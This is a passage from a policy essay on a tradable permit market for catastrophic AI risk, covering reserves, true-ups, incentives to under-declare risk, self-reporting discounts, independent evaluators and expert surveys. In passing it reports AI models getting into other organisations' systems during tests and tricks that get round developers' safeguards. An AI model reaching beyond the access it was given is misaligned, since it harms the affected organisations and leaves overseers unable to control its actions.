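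This is fair to A only if the reserve covers its shortfalls. If A had to surrender extra permits when it underestimated and also lost its surplus permits to the reserve when it overestimated, it would be back under the upward-only rule. California has moved towards refunds. For fuel reported from 2025, CARB carries out a "credit true up" after each annual verification, and only credits not covered by the true up go to the buffer account.

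### California's forest reserve

California's carbon market has a much larger reserve for forests. Landowners earn offset credits by storing carbon in trees, and the state promises that the carbon will stay there for 100 years. Each project puts some of its credits into a common buffer pool. If a fire that isn't the owner's fault burns the trees, CARB cancels one credit from the pool for each tonne lost, and the buyers keep their credits.

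*California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, a 2022 analysis by researchers at the non-profit CarbonPlan and two other institutions, found that the pool was much too small. By January 2022, it had received 31.0 million credits, or 13.4% of all offset credits California had issued. Fires had already used 95–114% of the part meant to cover a century of fires. A single tree disease, sudden oak death, could eventually use 82–159% of the part meant for all diseases and insects.

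The researchers found no analysis that justified the size of the contributions. Projects contributed 2–4% of their credits for fire risk, at the same rates in upstate New York as in the dry American West. Contributions were also based on the carbon that had earned credits, although a fire can burn every tree on the site. For 74 projects, the contributions were 16.8% of the credited carbon but only 4.5% of all the carbon at risk.

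A permit regulator would make a similar mistake if it set each developer's contribution as a percentage of declared risk, because that ignores how far the estimate might rise.

The Climate Trust, an organisation that works on carbon offsets, argued that new projects in places with fewer fires, such as coastal Alaska, could refill the pool. The researchers replied that new projects would bring new risks, and that nobody had shown they would do better on every type of loss. Badgley and Cullenward (2022), in *California forest carbon buffer pool update*, qualified the original finding by noting that exhausting the fire portion did not mean the whole pool was about to run out, because any credit in it can cover any kind of loss.

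Since then, the pool has shrunk. *California's shrinking buffer pool* (Badgley, 2024) reports that it peaked at 31.64 million credits in the third quarter of 2023 and lost about 4.38 million over the next two quarters. It had gained only 2.74 million in all of 2022 and 2023. In July 2026 a fire burned more than half of a project in Oregon. *The 2026 fire season has officially begun for California forest offset projects* (Badgley, 2026) predicted that this would remove more than 500,000 credits from the pool, or roughly 2% of what remained. That implies a balance of about 25 million, which is still large but has to last for most of a century.

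One project could take more than half of that. If fires reduce a forest's carbon below a set minimum, the project ends and the pool has to replace every credit the project ever earned. For the Colville project in Washington State, Badgley and Cullenward put this at about 15.2 million credits. Colville was burning again in July 2026. One large error could similarly empty a permit reserve for three developers. A reserve holding 13.4% of a 1,000-unit cap would have 134 permits, fewer than A's shortfall alone.

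The official balance can also lag far behind the real losses. CarbonPlan (2025) found that the loss from a major fire five years earlier was still not public and that CARB had not yet deducted it from the pool. A draft of California's 2026 carbon-market rules would also have made losses look smaller. According to CFCC, an industry group that objected to the bias, the draft required estimates of surviving carbon to "err on the side of overestimating" to keep credits in the pool.

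An AI regulator in charge of a reserve would have the same reason to avoid raising a model's risk estimate, since each increase could reduce the reserve. The independent evaluator should therefore set the revised estimate, and the regulator should deduct the permits from the reserve at once, correcting the figure later if necessary.

CARB had announced plans to reform the pool by late 2023, according to CarbonPlan (2023). State law requires CARB to report to the legislature on the offset programme by 31 December 2026 (Mason, 2026).

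### Reserves in Québec and under Kyoto

Québec, whose carbon market is linked to California's, keeps 3% of the offset credits it issues in an account for replacing invalid ones. The project's promoter must replace them first, and the account covers them if the promoter doesn't, so buyers keep their credits. A small levy is enough if invalid credits are rare, but it takes a long time to build a reserve that can cover a big failure. If the regulator took 3% of A's 150 credits for DNA screening, the reserve would receive 4.5. It would need contributions from more than 33 batches of that size to replace one that was entirely worthless.

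The Kyoto Protocol required each country to hold a reserve of its own permits instead of contributing to a common pool. The reserve had to be at least 90% of the country's allocation or five times its most recently reviewed annual emissions, whichever was lower. This stopped countries from selling permits they clearly needed.

The limit would not have stopped A from selling all 150 of its spare permits, because A only had to keep the lower of 90% of its allocation (360 permits) and its latest approved estimate (250). Since the limit depends on the approved estimate, it fails when that estimate is wrong. If A had been required to keep 90% of its allocation whatever its declared risk, it could have sold only 40 permits and would have had 110 left to cover the shortfall. But B would then have had to find 110 permits elsewhere or make its models safer, even in years when A's estimate was right.

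A regulator could also hold the reserve in money instead of permits. In *Unraveling the Global Warming Regime Complex*, Bluemel proposed a Clean Development Fund, through which countries about to miss their Kyoto targets could pay for projects to cut emissions. Money takes up no room under the cap, but it would protect the public from AI risk only if the regulator could find someone able to reduce the risk by 150 units in time.

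### How large the reserve should be

Suppose four models each have a declared risk of 250 units, and each estimate has a 1/4 chance of rising by 150. On average, the reserve has to supply 4 × 1/4 × 150 = 150 permits. We can infer little from this average about how often 150 permits would be enough.

If the revisions are independent, the probability that all four estimates rise is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. But if a single discovery would raise all of them, the reserve has a 1 in 4 chance of needing 600 permits and otherwise needs none. The average need is 150 permits in both cases.

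| Permits in the reserve | Chance of covering every shortfall if revisions are independent | Chance if one discovery moves all four |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 74% | 75% |
| 300 | 95% | 75% |
| 450 | 99.6% | 75% |
| 600 | 100% | 100% |

With independent revisions, doubling the reserve from 150 permits to 300 removes most of the danger, leaving an average of only about 8 units uncovered. With a shared discovery, a reserve of 300 leaves an average of 75 units uncovered, and covering the whole shortfall takes at least 600 permits. In three years out of four, all 600 would sit unused, at a cost of $600 million if permits are worth $1 million each.

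Even a small chance of a shared discovery makes it much more likely that all four estimates rise. Suppose there is one chance in five that the estimates move together and four in five that they are independent. The chance that all four rise is then 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/256, or about 5%, which is nearly 14 times the chance under full independence.

Spreading the risk over more models doesn't solve this problem. If 40 small models carried the same total risk, independent errors would mostly cancel out and the draw on the reserve would usually be close to 150 permits. But a discovery that affected all 40 would still require 600.

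Estimates of AI risk are likely to rise together, for several reasons. Evaluators use many of the same tests, so if a test misses a dangerous ability in one model, it has probably missed it in others. Their calculations also share assumptions, such as how many groups would try to build a biological weapon. If evaluators double that number, every developer's estimated biological risk doubles. Developers also use similar training methods and safeguards, and a trick that gets round one company's safeguards may work on another's.

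They also make similar mistakes. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during tests. Some errors are specific to one company, such as the filters missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms. But when one company's error is discovered, others search for the same thing, so even separate mistakes may come to light together.

California's forests show how a reserve that looks diversified can fail when losses share a cause. In July 2026, drought and one regional lightning storm led to large fires in two projects in different states. *Increasingly active wildfire seasons threaten the sustainability of forest-backed carbon offset programs* (Badgley, 2024) reports that a record number of participating forests burned in 2024.

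I would size the reserve to cover individual errors, which takes about 300 permits in this example. When new science raises everyone's estimate, the regulator can revalue the permits. It should admit that past risk exceeded the cap rather than keep hundreds of permits unused to avoid saying so.

### Keeping developers careful

A reserve creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else pays for part of the consequences. The $20 million safety test reduces A's chance of owing 150 permits from 50% to 10%. If A has to pay the whole $150 million for those permits, the test saves it $60 million on average. If the reserve pays everything, A has no financial reason to run the test.

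A doesn't have to bear the full cost to stay careful. If A pays x million dollars of the bill, the test saves it 0.4x million on average, which exceeds the test's $20 million cost when x is above 50. The reserve could therefore supply almost 100 of the 150 permits and A would still run the test. The regulator won't know these figures in practice, so it should make A supply permits first and use the reserve for any A can't supply.

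*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making AI companies pay for each other's catastrophes. The simplest of the several remedies it discusses is an exhaustion threshold, under which others pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. Friedman warns that this could destroy a company close to an important safety breakthrough, or let a less careful competitor buy its technology. The alternative is to help the company earlier and treat the help as a loan.

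Contributions can also depend on risk. Three developers might each declare 250 units but have different chances of a large increase, so that their average upward revisions are 5, 37.5 and 90 permits. A flat levy that raised the same total would take about 44 permits from each. The most predictable developer would then contribute almost nine times what it was likely to draw from the reserve, and the least predictable about half. If each developer instead contributed its own average, it could reduce its contribution by testing more before release. Participation should be compulsory, because otherwise the most predictable developers would leave.

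California's fuel standard also penalises underestimates. Since the 2025 reporting year, a producer whose fuel proves dirtier than its certified figure owes four times the difference, and CARB also cancels the excess credits. For 2025 and 2026, CARB exempts producers that can show the whole difference comes from an update to CARB's calculator. A permit regulator should make the same exception when the whole difference comes from new science.

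### Collecting from the industry afterwards

American nuclear operators provide most of their accident cover without setting the money aside. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they buy $500 million of ordinary insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year. These retrospective premiums, which no accident has yet triggered, could raise about $15 billion from around 95 reactors.

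A permit regulator could do the same with permits. If A had closed, it could collect the missing 150 from B and C in proportion to their risk:

B: 150 × 450 ÷ 750 = 90

C: 150 × 300 ÷ 750 = 60

An annual limit would make the loss easier to absorb. If neither developer had to give up more than 10% of its allocation in a year, each would lose 30 permits a year until it had surrendered its full share. C would finish in two years and B in three.

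This arrangement leaves no permits unused in years without a shortfall. But it can only reduce future risk, whereas a reserve keeps room under the cap before anyone discovers the error. It also fails when a discovery raises every party's risk estimate, because B and C then need more permits themselves.

The nuclear industry's experience suggests that companies with a shared stake in safety can police each other. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that members of the plant operators' own insurance company must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares advice. The institute once got a chief executive dismissed by passing on safety warnings that the company had ignored. Shared payments don't fully explain the institute's success, which Trout attributes partly to peer pressure, the threat of government action and the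 public's tendency to blame the whole industry for one accident.

Trout recommends requiring AI developers to carry insurance and limiting how much they can owe. The insurance would cover harm from events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Insurers would have to pool their money to offer so much cover, and would then have good reason to inspect developers and pay for safety research. They would face the same difficulty as an AI evaluator, because there have been too few catastrophes to calculate a premium from.

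If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, Friedman would make the other developers pay the rest in proportion to their riskiness. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, model size and AI revenue. The proposal is based on the American system of guaranty associations, in which insurers cover the unpaid claims of a member that goes bankrupt.

A permit market already has a risk estimate for each developer, but using it to divide a permit shortfall among developers would give them another reason to understate their risk. If B declared 400 units instead of 450, its share of A's shortfall would fall from 90 permits to about 86. Computing power is a cruder measure but harder to disguise.

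Friedman's payments come after a catastrophe, when there may not be enough money to cover the damage. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which is more than any group of AI companies could pay. A true-up happens before a catastrophe, while the developers are still in business and can make their models safer.

Friedman also argues that moral hazard could be useful. If B and C would have to pay for A's recklessness, they have a reason to watch A closely, share safety tools and press it to be careful. That works when payment depends on a catastrophe, because B and C can avoid paying only by helping to prevent it. But under the common reserve, they would owe permits for A as soon as an evaluator raised A's risk estimate. They could avoid that by making A safer, or by keeping quiet about evidence that A's models were dangerous.

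## What developers will declare and whether they will look for bad news

The true-up rule also affects what A declares. A does best to declare a low figure and see whether anyone corrects it if missing permits will cost little later, and to declare more than it expects if they will cost a lot. The evaluator checks the declaration, so A can't choose any number it likes, but when the evidence could support anything from 200 to 400 units, A can influence the result through the tests it runs and the records it hands over.

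### The cheapest declaration

Suppose developer A declares that its model carries d units of risk and surrenders d permits. If a full review would put the risk above d, the regulator finds the shortfall with probability q. When the regulator finds it, A gives up m permits for each one missing, counting any fine at its value in permits. If A has declared too much, it gets nothing back.

expected cost = d + q × m × average shortfall

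Declaring one more unit costs A one permit. It saves qm permits on average if the true risk is higher than d, and nothing otherwise. A should therefore raise its declaration until:

probability that the true risk exceeds d = 1 ÷ (q × m)

If the regulator finds every shortfall and charges double for it, the probability is one half, so A declares the median of the possible risks. If qm is below 1, each unit declared costs more than it saves in expected charges, even when the true risk is certain to exceed the declaration, so the cheapest declaration is zero.

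This is a problem for the simplest true-up rule, under which A only has to supply the missing permits. With m = 1, qm is less than 1 unless detection is certain.

Suppose a model's risk will prove to be 200 units with probability 3/4 or 400 with probability 1/4, an average of 250. If A declares 200, it must surrender an average of 200 + qm × 1/4 × 200 = 200 + 50qm permits, compared with 400 in every case if it declares 400. A should switch from declaring 200 to declaring 400 when qm passes 4.

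| qm | Cost of declaring 0 | Cost of declaring 200 | Cost of declaring 250 | Cost of declaring 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 125 | 225 | 269 | 400 |
| 2 | 500 | 300 | 325 | 400 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 6 | 1,500 | 500 | 475 | 400 |

For actual risk to match the cap on average, A must declare 250, but some other figure always costs A the same or less. If every developer had such a model and declared 200, a cap of 1,000 would allow an average of 1,250 units of risk. If they all declared 400, it would allow only 625. California's fuel standard charges four times the difference when a fuel proves dirtier than certified. At that rate, a producer with these odds would pay the same on average whether it declared the low figure or the high one.

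Refunds lower the value of qm above which A should declare 400. If A gets every surplus permit back, it gives up an average of 400 − 3/4 × 200 = 250 permits by declaring 400, so it should do so as soon as qm passes 1. A loses little by declaring 400, but B can't use the surplus permits until the review is over.

The regulator can get A to declare the average by charging for errors in both directions. A settles the exact difference first, by surrendering permits or getting them back, and then surrenders more permits as a charge proportional to the square of the error. At 0.001 permits per squared unit, this charge averages 7.5 permits if A declares 250, 10 if it declares 200 and 30 if it declares 400.

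This is a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they report what they believe. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) notes that such a rule still works if the checker scores only some of the reports. But A's declaration also determines how many permits it surrenders, and a developer that escapes review keeps whatever it saved by declaring too little. If the regulator reviewed only 90% of developers, A's best declaration would fall from 250 to about 194. The regulator should therefore review every developer or increase the charge.

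### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that permits cost the same now and later. If bad news about A raises their price from $1 million to $1.2 million, A should switch to declaring 400 when qm passes 3.3. If C can charge $3 million, the switching point falls to 1.3. If a developer expects prices to fall, its switching point rises.

It also assumes that A doesn't mind whether it pays now or later. California has eight years to find an error in an emissions report. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a permit owed in eight years is worth only 0.47 permits today. Even if the regulator is certain to find the shortfall and charges double, A's cheapest declaration is zero. Charging interest at A's discount rate would remove the advantage of paying later.

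The third assumption is that A cares only about its average cost. With certain detection and m = 3, declaring 200 costs an average of 350 permits, which is 50 less than declaring 400. But A would have a one-in-four chance of giving up 800, and a cautious company might declare 400 to avoid that. A company close to bankruptcy has less to lose. If A has only 40 permits' worth of assets left after its first surrender, declaring 200 costs it at most 200 + 1/4 × 40 = 210 on average, whatever the multiple.

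Finally, the formula treats the later review as the truth, but the review is only another estimate, so A is predicting what an evaluator will conclude. Lehmann describes an experiment in which 1,284 people made forecasts. Some were rewarded for how well they predicted a skilled team's forecasts, and they did about as well as people whose rewards depended on the real outcomes.

This method's weakness is that it doesn't reward knowledge nobody else has. In Lehmann's example, two players earn a reward if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. A has a similar reason to leave out a danger it doesn't expect the evaluator to find.

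### False reports in laboratory markets

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *Emissions variability in tradable permit markets with imperfect enforcement and banking*, tested what people report when bad news arrives after they have made their plans. They ran 16 sessions of eight students. Every student had to account for ten units of emissions per round by cutting them or holding permits. The students traded for three minutes and chose how much to cut. A random shock then raised or lowered their emissions by up to two units. The students had two more minutes to trade, as in a reconciliation period, before reporting their own emissions.

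An inspector checked each student with a probability of 30%. For each missing permit, the student paid a fine of 60 and lost one permit from the next round. Students who were fined moved to a stricter group, with a 50% chance of inspection and a fine of 150, until an inspection found them compliant. At the predicted permit price of about 90, qm (the expected penalty for a missing permit divided by the permit price) was about 0.5 in the first group and 1.3 in the stricter one, so cheating was profitable only in the first.

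The students responded much as the formula predicts. Being in the stricter group raised the probability of compliance by 28%. Each unit of bad luck in a student's own emissions lowered it by 7%, which suggests that people are more likely to cheat when a shortage surprises them. A is in a similar position after a revision.

In half of the sessions, students could save unused permits for later rounds. Saving steadied prices. When each student's shock was independent, prices moved by an average of 6 after the shocks, compared with 18 without saving. When shocks tended to hit everyone in the same direction, prices moved by 11 instead of 28. But saving also lowered the probability of compliance by 11%. Average emissions exceeded the cap in all eight sessions with saving and in four of the eight without it. Cason and Gangadharan think students saw more to gain from under-reporting when they could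 save the permits to use or sell later. A regulator that lets developers save permits would therefore need stronger checks on their declarations.

Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon (2011), in *An experimental analysis of compliance in dynamic emissions markets*, pointed out that this design used the same penalty for false reports and for holding too few permits. They separated the two penalties in an experiment with 72 students who could save permits. The fine for a false report was 60, and a student caught filing one also had to surrender the hidden permit, worth about 79. That makes m about 1.8. When inspectors checked 70% of reports, qm was 1.2 and 8.25% of reports were false. When they checked 35%, qm was 0.6 and 27.42% were false.

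Most students told the truth even when lying paid, but they were earning about $25 a session, and a company with $150 million at stake may be less honest. Students rarely held too few permits in either version, although the fine for that was only about a quarter of the permit price. Stranlund and colleagues conclude that the main task in such markets is getting truthful reports, and that heavy fines for missing permits do little.

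### Why a developer might not look

The students knew their own emissions, but A may not know its own risk until it runs a test. Testing can also make a shortfall much easier for the regulator to find.

A costly internal review at the Coors Brewing Company in Colorado found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state would never have known about the emissions if Coors hadn't disclosed them, but it used the disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses the case to explain why ordinary fines lead firms to investigate too little. An investigation leaves records and witnesses, so it raises the chance of a fine for any problem the firm doesn't fix. A firm that stays ignorant can also expect a fine smaller than the harm it causes, so it undervalues finding and fixing the problem.

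Suppose A has declared 250 units and there is a 1/4 chance that its risk is really 400. A test on the first day would show whether it is, and the law would require A to report the result. If the risk is 400, A could fix the fault at once for $40 million instead of buying 150 permits for $150 million. If A doesn't test, there is a 20% chance that somebody else discovers any fault.

With m = 1, not testing costs A an average of 1/4 × 0.2 × $150 million = $7.5 million. Testing costs 1/4 × $40 million = $10 million, plus the price of the test. A would therefore refuse even a free test, although testing would remove an average of 37.5 units of risk.

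*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that California's duty to report critical safety incidents creates no new liability for harm. If a report could also lead to a developer having to surrender 150 permits, developers would have a much stronger reason not to look for incidents.

### Lower charges for developers that come forward

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) proposes charging people who report their own violation no more than the penalty they could expect if they kept quiet. Violators then report, and people have as much reason as before to avoid committing a violation. The regulator also saves money because it doesn't have to investigate those who report.

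If A keeps quiet, it can expect to lose qm permits for each missing permit. With q = 0.2 and m = 3, that is 0.6 per missing permit, or 90 for a shortfall of 150, so the regulator would have to forgive the other 60 to persuade A to come forward. To collect all 150, the regulator needs to charge at least five times the shortfall when A hides it.

Kaplow and Shavell assume that violators already know what they have done. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that a discount can also reward a firm for investigating itself, if the regulator bases the higher charge on its chance of finding a problem in a firm that hasn't investigated. That chance is 20% for A, so the charge is again multiplied by five. If A doesn't test, it now pays an average of 1/4 × 0.2 × 5 × $150 million = $37.5 million. Testing still costs $10 million plus the price of the test, so A would pay up to $27.5 million for the test.

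The five-fold charge comes to $750 million, which A may not be able to pay. It would also be unfair if no existing test could have revealed the fault. To avoid that unfairness, Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest an extra fine only for harm that the firm would have fixed if it had known about it. A regulator could likewise reserve the higher charge for faults that A could have found with a known test and fixed at a reasonable cost.

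A discount can also encourage developers to confess tactically. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a firm might disclose minor problems to distract the regulator from serious ones. The regulator must therefore keep checking developers that come forward. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000) found that self-policing reduces inspection costs but can't eliminate them, because firms need a credible reason to fear being caught.

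Under an audit policy adopted in 1995, EPA waived the part of a fine that reflects a violation's seriousness if a firm found the violation through systematic audits, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. The policy excluded violations that might cause serious harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes similar protection for AI developers, again with exceptions for some serious or bad-faith cases. A permit market deals only with possible catastrophes, so an exception for serious harm could exclude almost every case. Excluding only developers that acted in bad faith would be better.

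### Compulsory tests and independent evaluators

The regulator can also take away A's choice by requiring tests on fixed dates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less careful rivals. A shared timetable reduces that disadvantage. It should include models that developers use only internally. According to *The Conscience Fallacy*, METR argues that testing shortly before public release misses risks that arise earlier.

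A could still run a required test badly. If it gave a dangerous model too little time or poor tools, the model might look incapable. A could also avoid writing down what its staff noticed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies tend to suppress records of danger unless the law requires them to keep them and lets outsiders examine them. Compulsory testing therefore needs a duty to keep full records and an evaluator that can repeat the tests.

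The evaluator has to be financially independent of the developer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, sometimes paying them less than it cost to take the readings. Under this system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit, often only just below it.

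For half of the plants in their experiment, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated a random 20% of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most.

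This is good evidence for having the regulator choose and pay AI evaluators. Repeat checks would be less reliable for AI than for chimneys, though, because a second evaluator may use the same tests as the first and miss the same danger.

### Whistleblowers and missing data

Protecting whistleblowers makes it harder to hide a bad result. But employees can't report the result of a test that A never ran, so protection alone could discourage testing. If a hidden result's chance of coming out rises from 30% to 80% while the chance of discovery without a test stays at 20%, a developer that planned to hide bad results has a stronger reason not to test. Whistleblower protection therefore works best when testing is compulsory, and employees can then also report that A skipped a test or ran it badly.

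Pfaff and Sanchirico would lower the fine when the way a violation is discovered, such as through an internal document, suggests that the firm had investigated. In their example, a regulator catches 30% of violators that investigated and 15% of those that didn't. Documents lead to 70% of the detections in the first group and 20% in the second. Fines of 1⅓ times the harm with a document and eight times without one make the expected fine equal to the harm whether or not the firm investigated. (Their article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the calculation works only with 1⅓.) For A's shortfall of 150 permits, the higher charge would be 1,200 permits, more than the entire cap. The idea is more useful as a reason for leniency when A's own records reveal the problem.

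A high default estimate gives A a more direct reason to test. US sulphur dioxide rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, set high defaults for periods when a power station's monitor fails to record data. If the monitor has been available 80–90% of the time, the operator must fill each gap with the highest reading from the previous 720 valid hours. Below 80%, the operator must use the highest concentration the plant could produce.

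The EU's carbon charge on imports such as steel uses a milder version. Importers can use default values instead of actual emissions data, but S&P Global reports that the EU will add a penalty of 10% to the defaults for several products in 2026, rising to 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028.

If a regulator added 30% to A's average of 250 units, the default would be 325. A developer that didn't know its risk would save an average of 75 permits by testing. But one that had secretly tested and found a risk of 400 would save 75 by claiming to have no data. To remove that incentive to hide bad results, the default has to be at least as high as the worst plausible result, here 400.

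For some AI risks, the worst plausible result could exceed the entire cap. The regulator can limit the problem by setting a separate default for each required test, equal to the increase a bad result would cause. If A skips a test of whether its model can help make a virus, the evaluator assumes the model can. Tests that nobody has invented yet should have no default, since A couldn't have run them.

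### Asking experts instead

Another way to get around A's incentives is to base the estimate on a survey of experts. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the US government insure AI developers against disasters too large for private insurers. Developers would have to join and pay a fee for each large training run. The fee would depend on a regular survey in which respondents estimate, for example, how likely a particular disaster is within a given time if someone trains a model with a given amount of computing power. Respondents would include both developers and independent experts.

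The government can't reward accurate answers in the usual way, because nobody could collect a reward after a global catastrophe. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum instead, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn more for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

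Suppose people are asked whether A's risk is above 300 units. Everyone predicts that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Each person who said yes scores ln(40 ÷ 25) = 0.47, and each person who said no scores ln(60 ÷ 75) = −0.22. The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high expects that view to be more common than other people predict, so the honest answer has the best expected score.

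This holds only if people have no other reason to lie and expect most of the others to be honest. Trout acknowledges that developers have such a reason, because lower estimates mean lower fees. If the regulator averaged 100 answers, A could cut the result by 2 units by answering 200 instead of 400, which would save it $2 million at $1 million a permit. Trout's solutions include making the survey rewards much larger, ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee, and making sure that most respondents are independent. The government would also fine developers for colluding and reward whistleblowers.

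Ignoring developer A's answer about itself removes A's direct reason to lie, but developers B and C might then exaggerate A's risk to burden a competitor. A large independent majority is a better safeguard.

The evidence for the method is also thin. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways to reward honest answers that nobody can check, and could not yet recommend using them in policy. In most tests of the Bayesian Truth Serum, researchers simply told people that honesty would earn them the most. That often made people more honest, but it doesn't show that the scoring works. The method also needs many respondents, while only a few people may understand a particular model.

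Published opinions further weaken the incentive to answer honestly. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) explains that the advantage of honest answers shrinks towards zero when people already know how common each answer is. Trout would bar participants from polling experts just before the official survey, but AI researchers often publish their views on risk.

Even if the survey worked perfectly, it would not make A look for bad news about its own models. A developer that discovered a hidden fault would still face higher costs if it told the other experts. The survey would be more useful for questions that no developer can answer from its records, such as how many groups are likely to attempt a biological attack. Evaluators could combine those answers with the results of compulsory tests.
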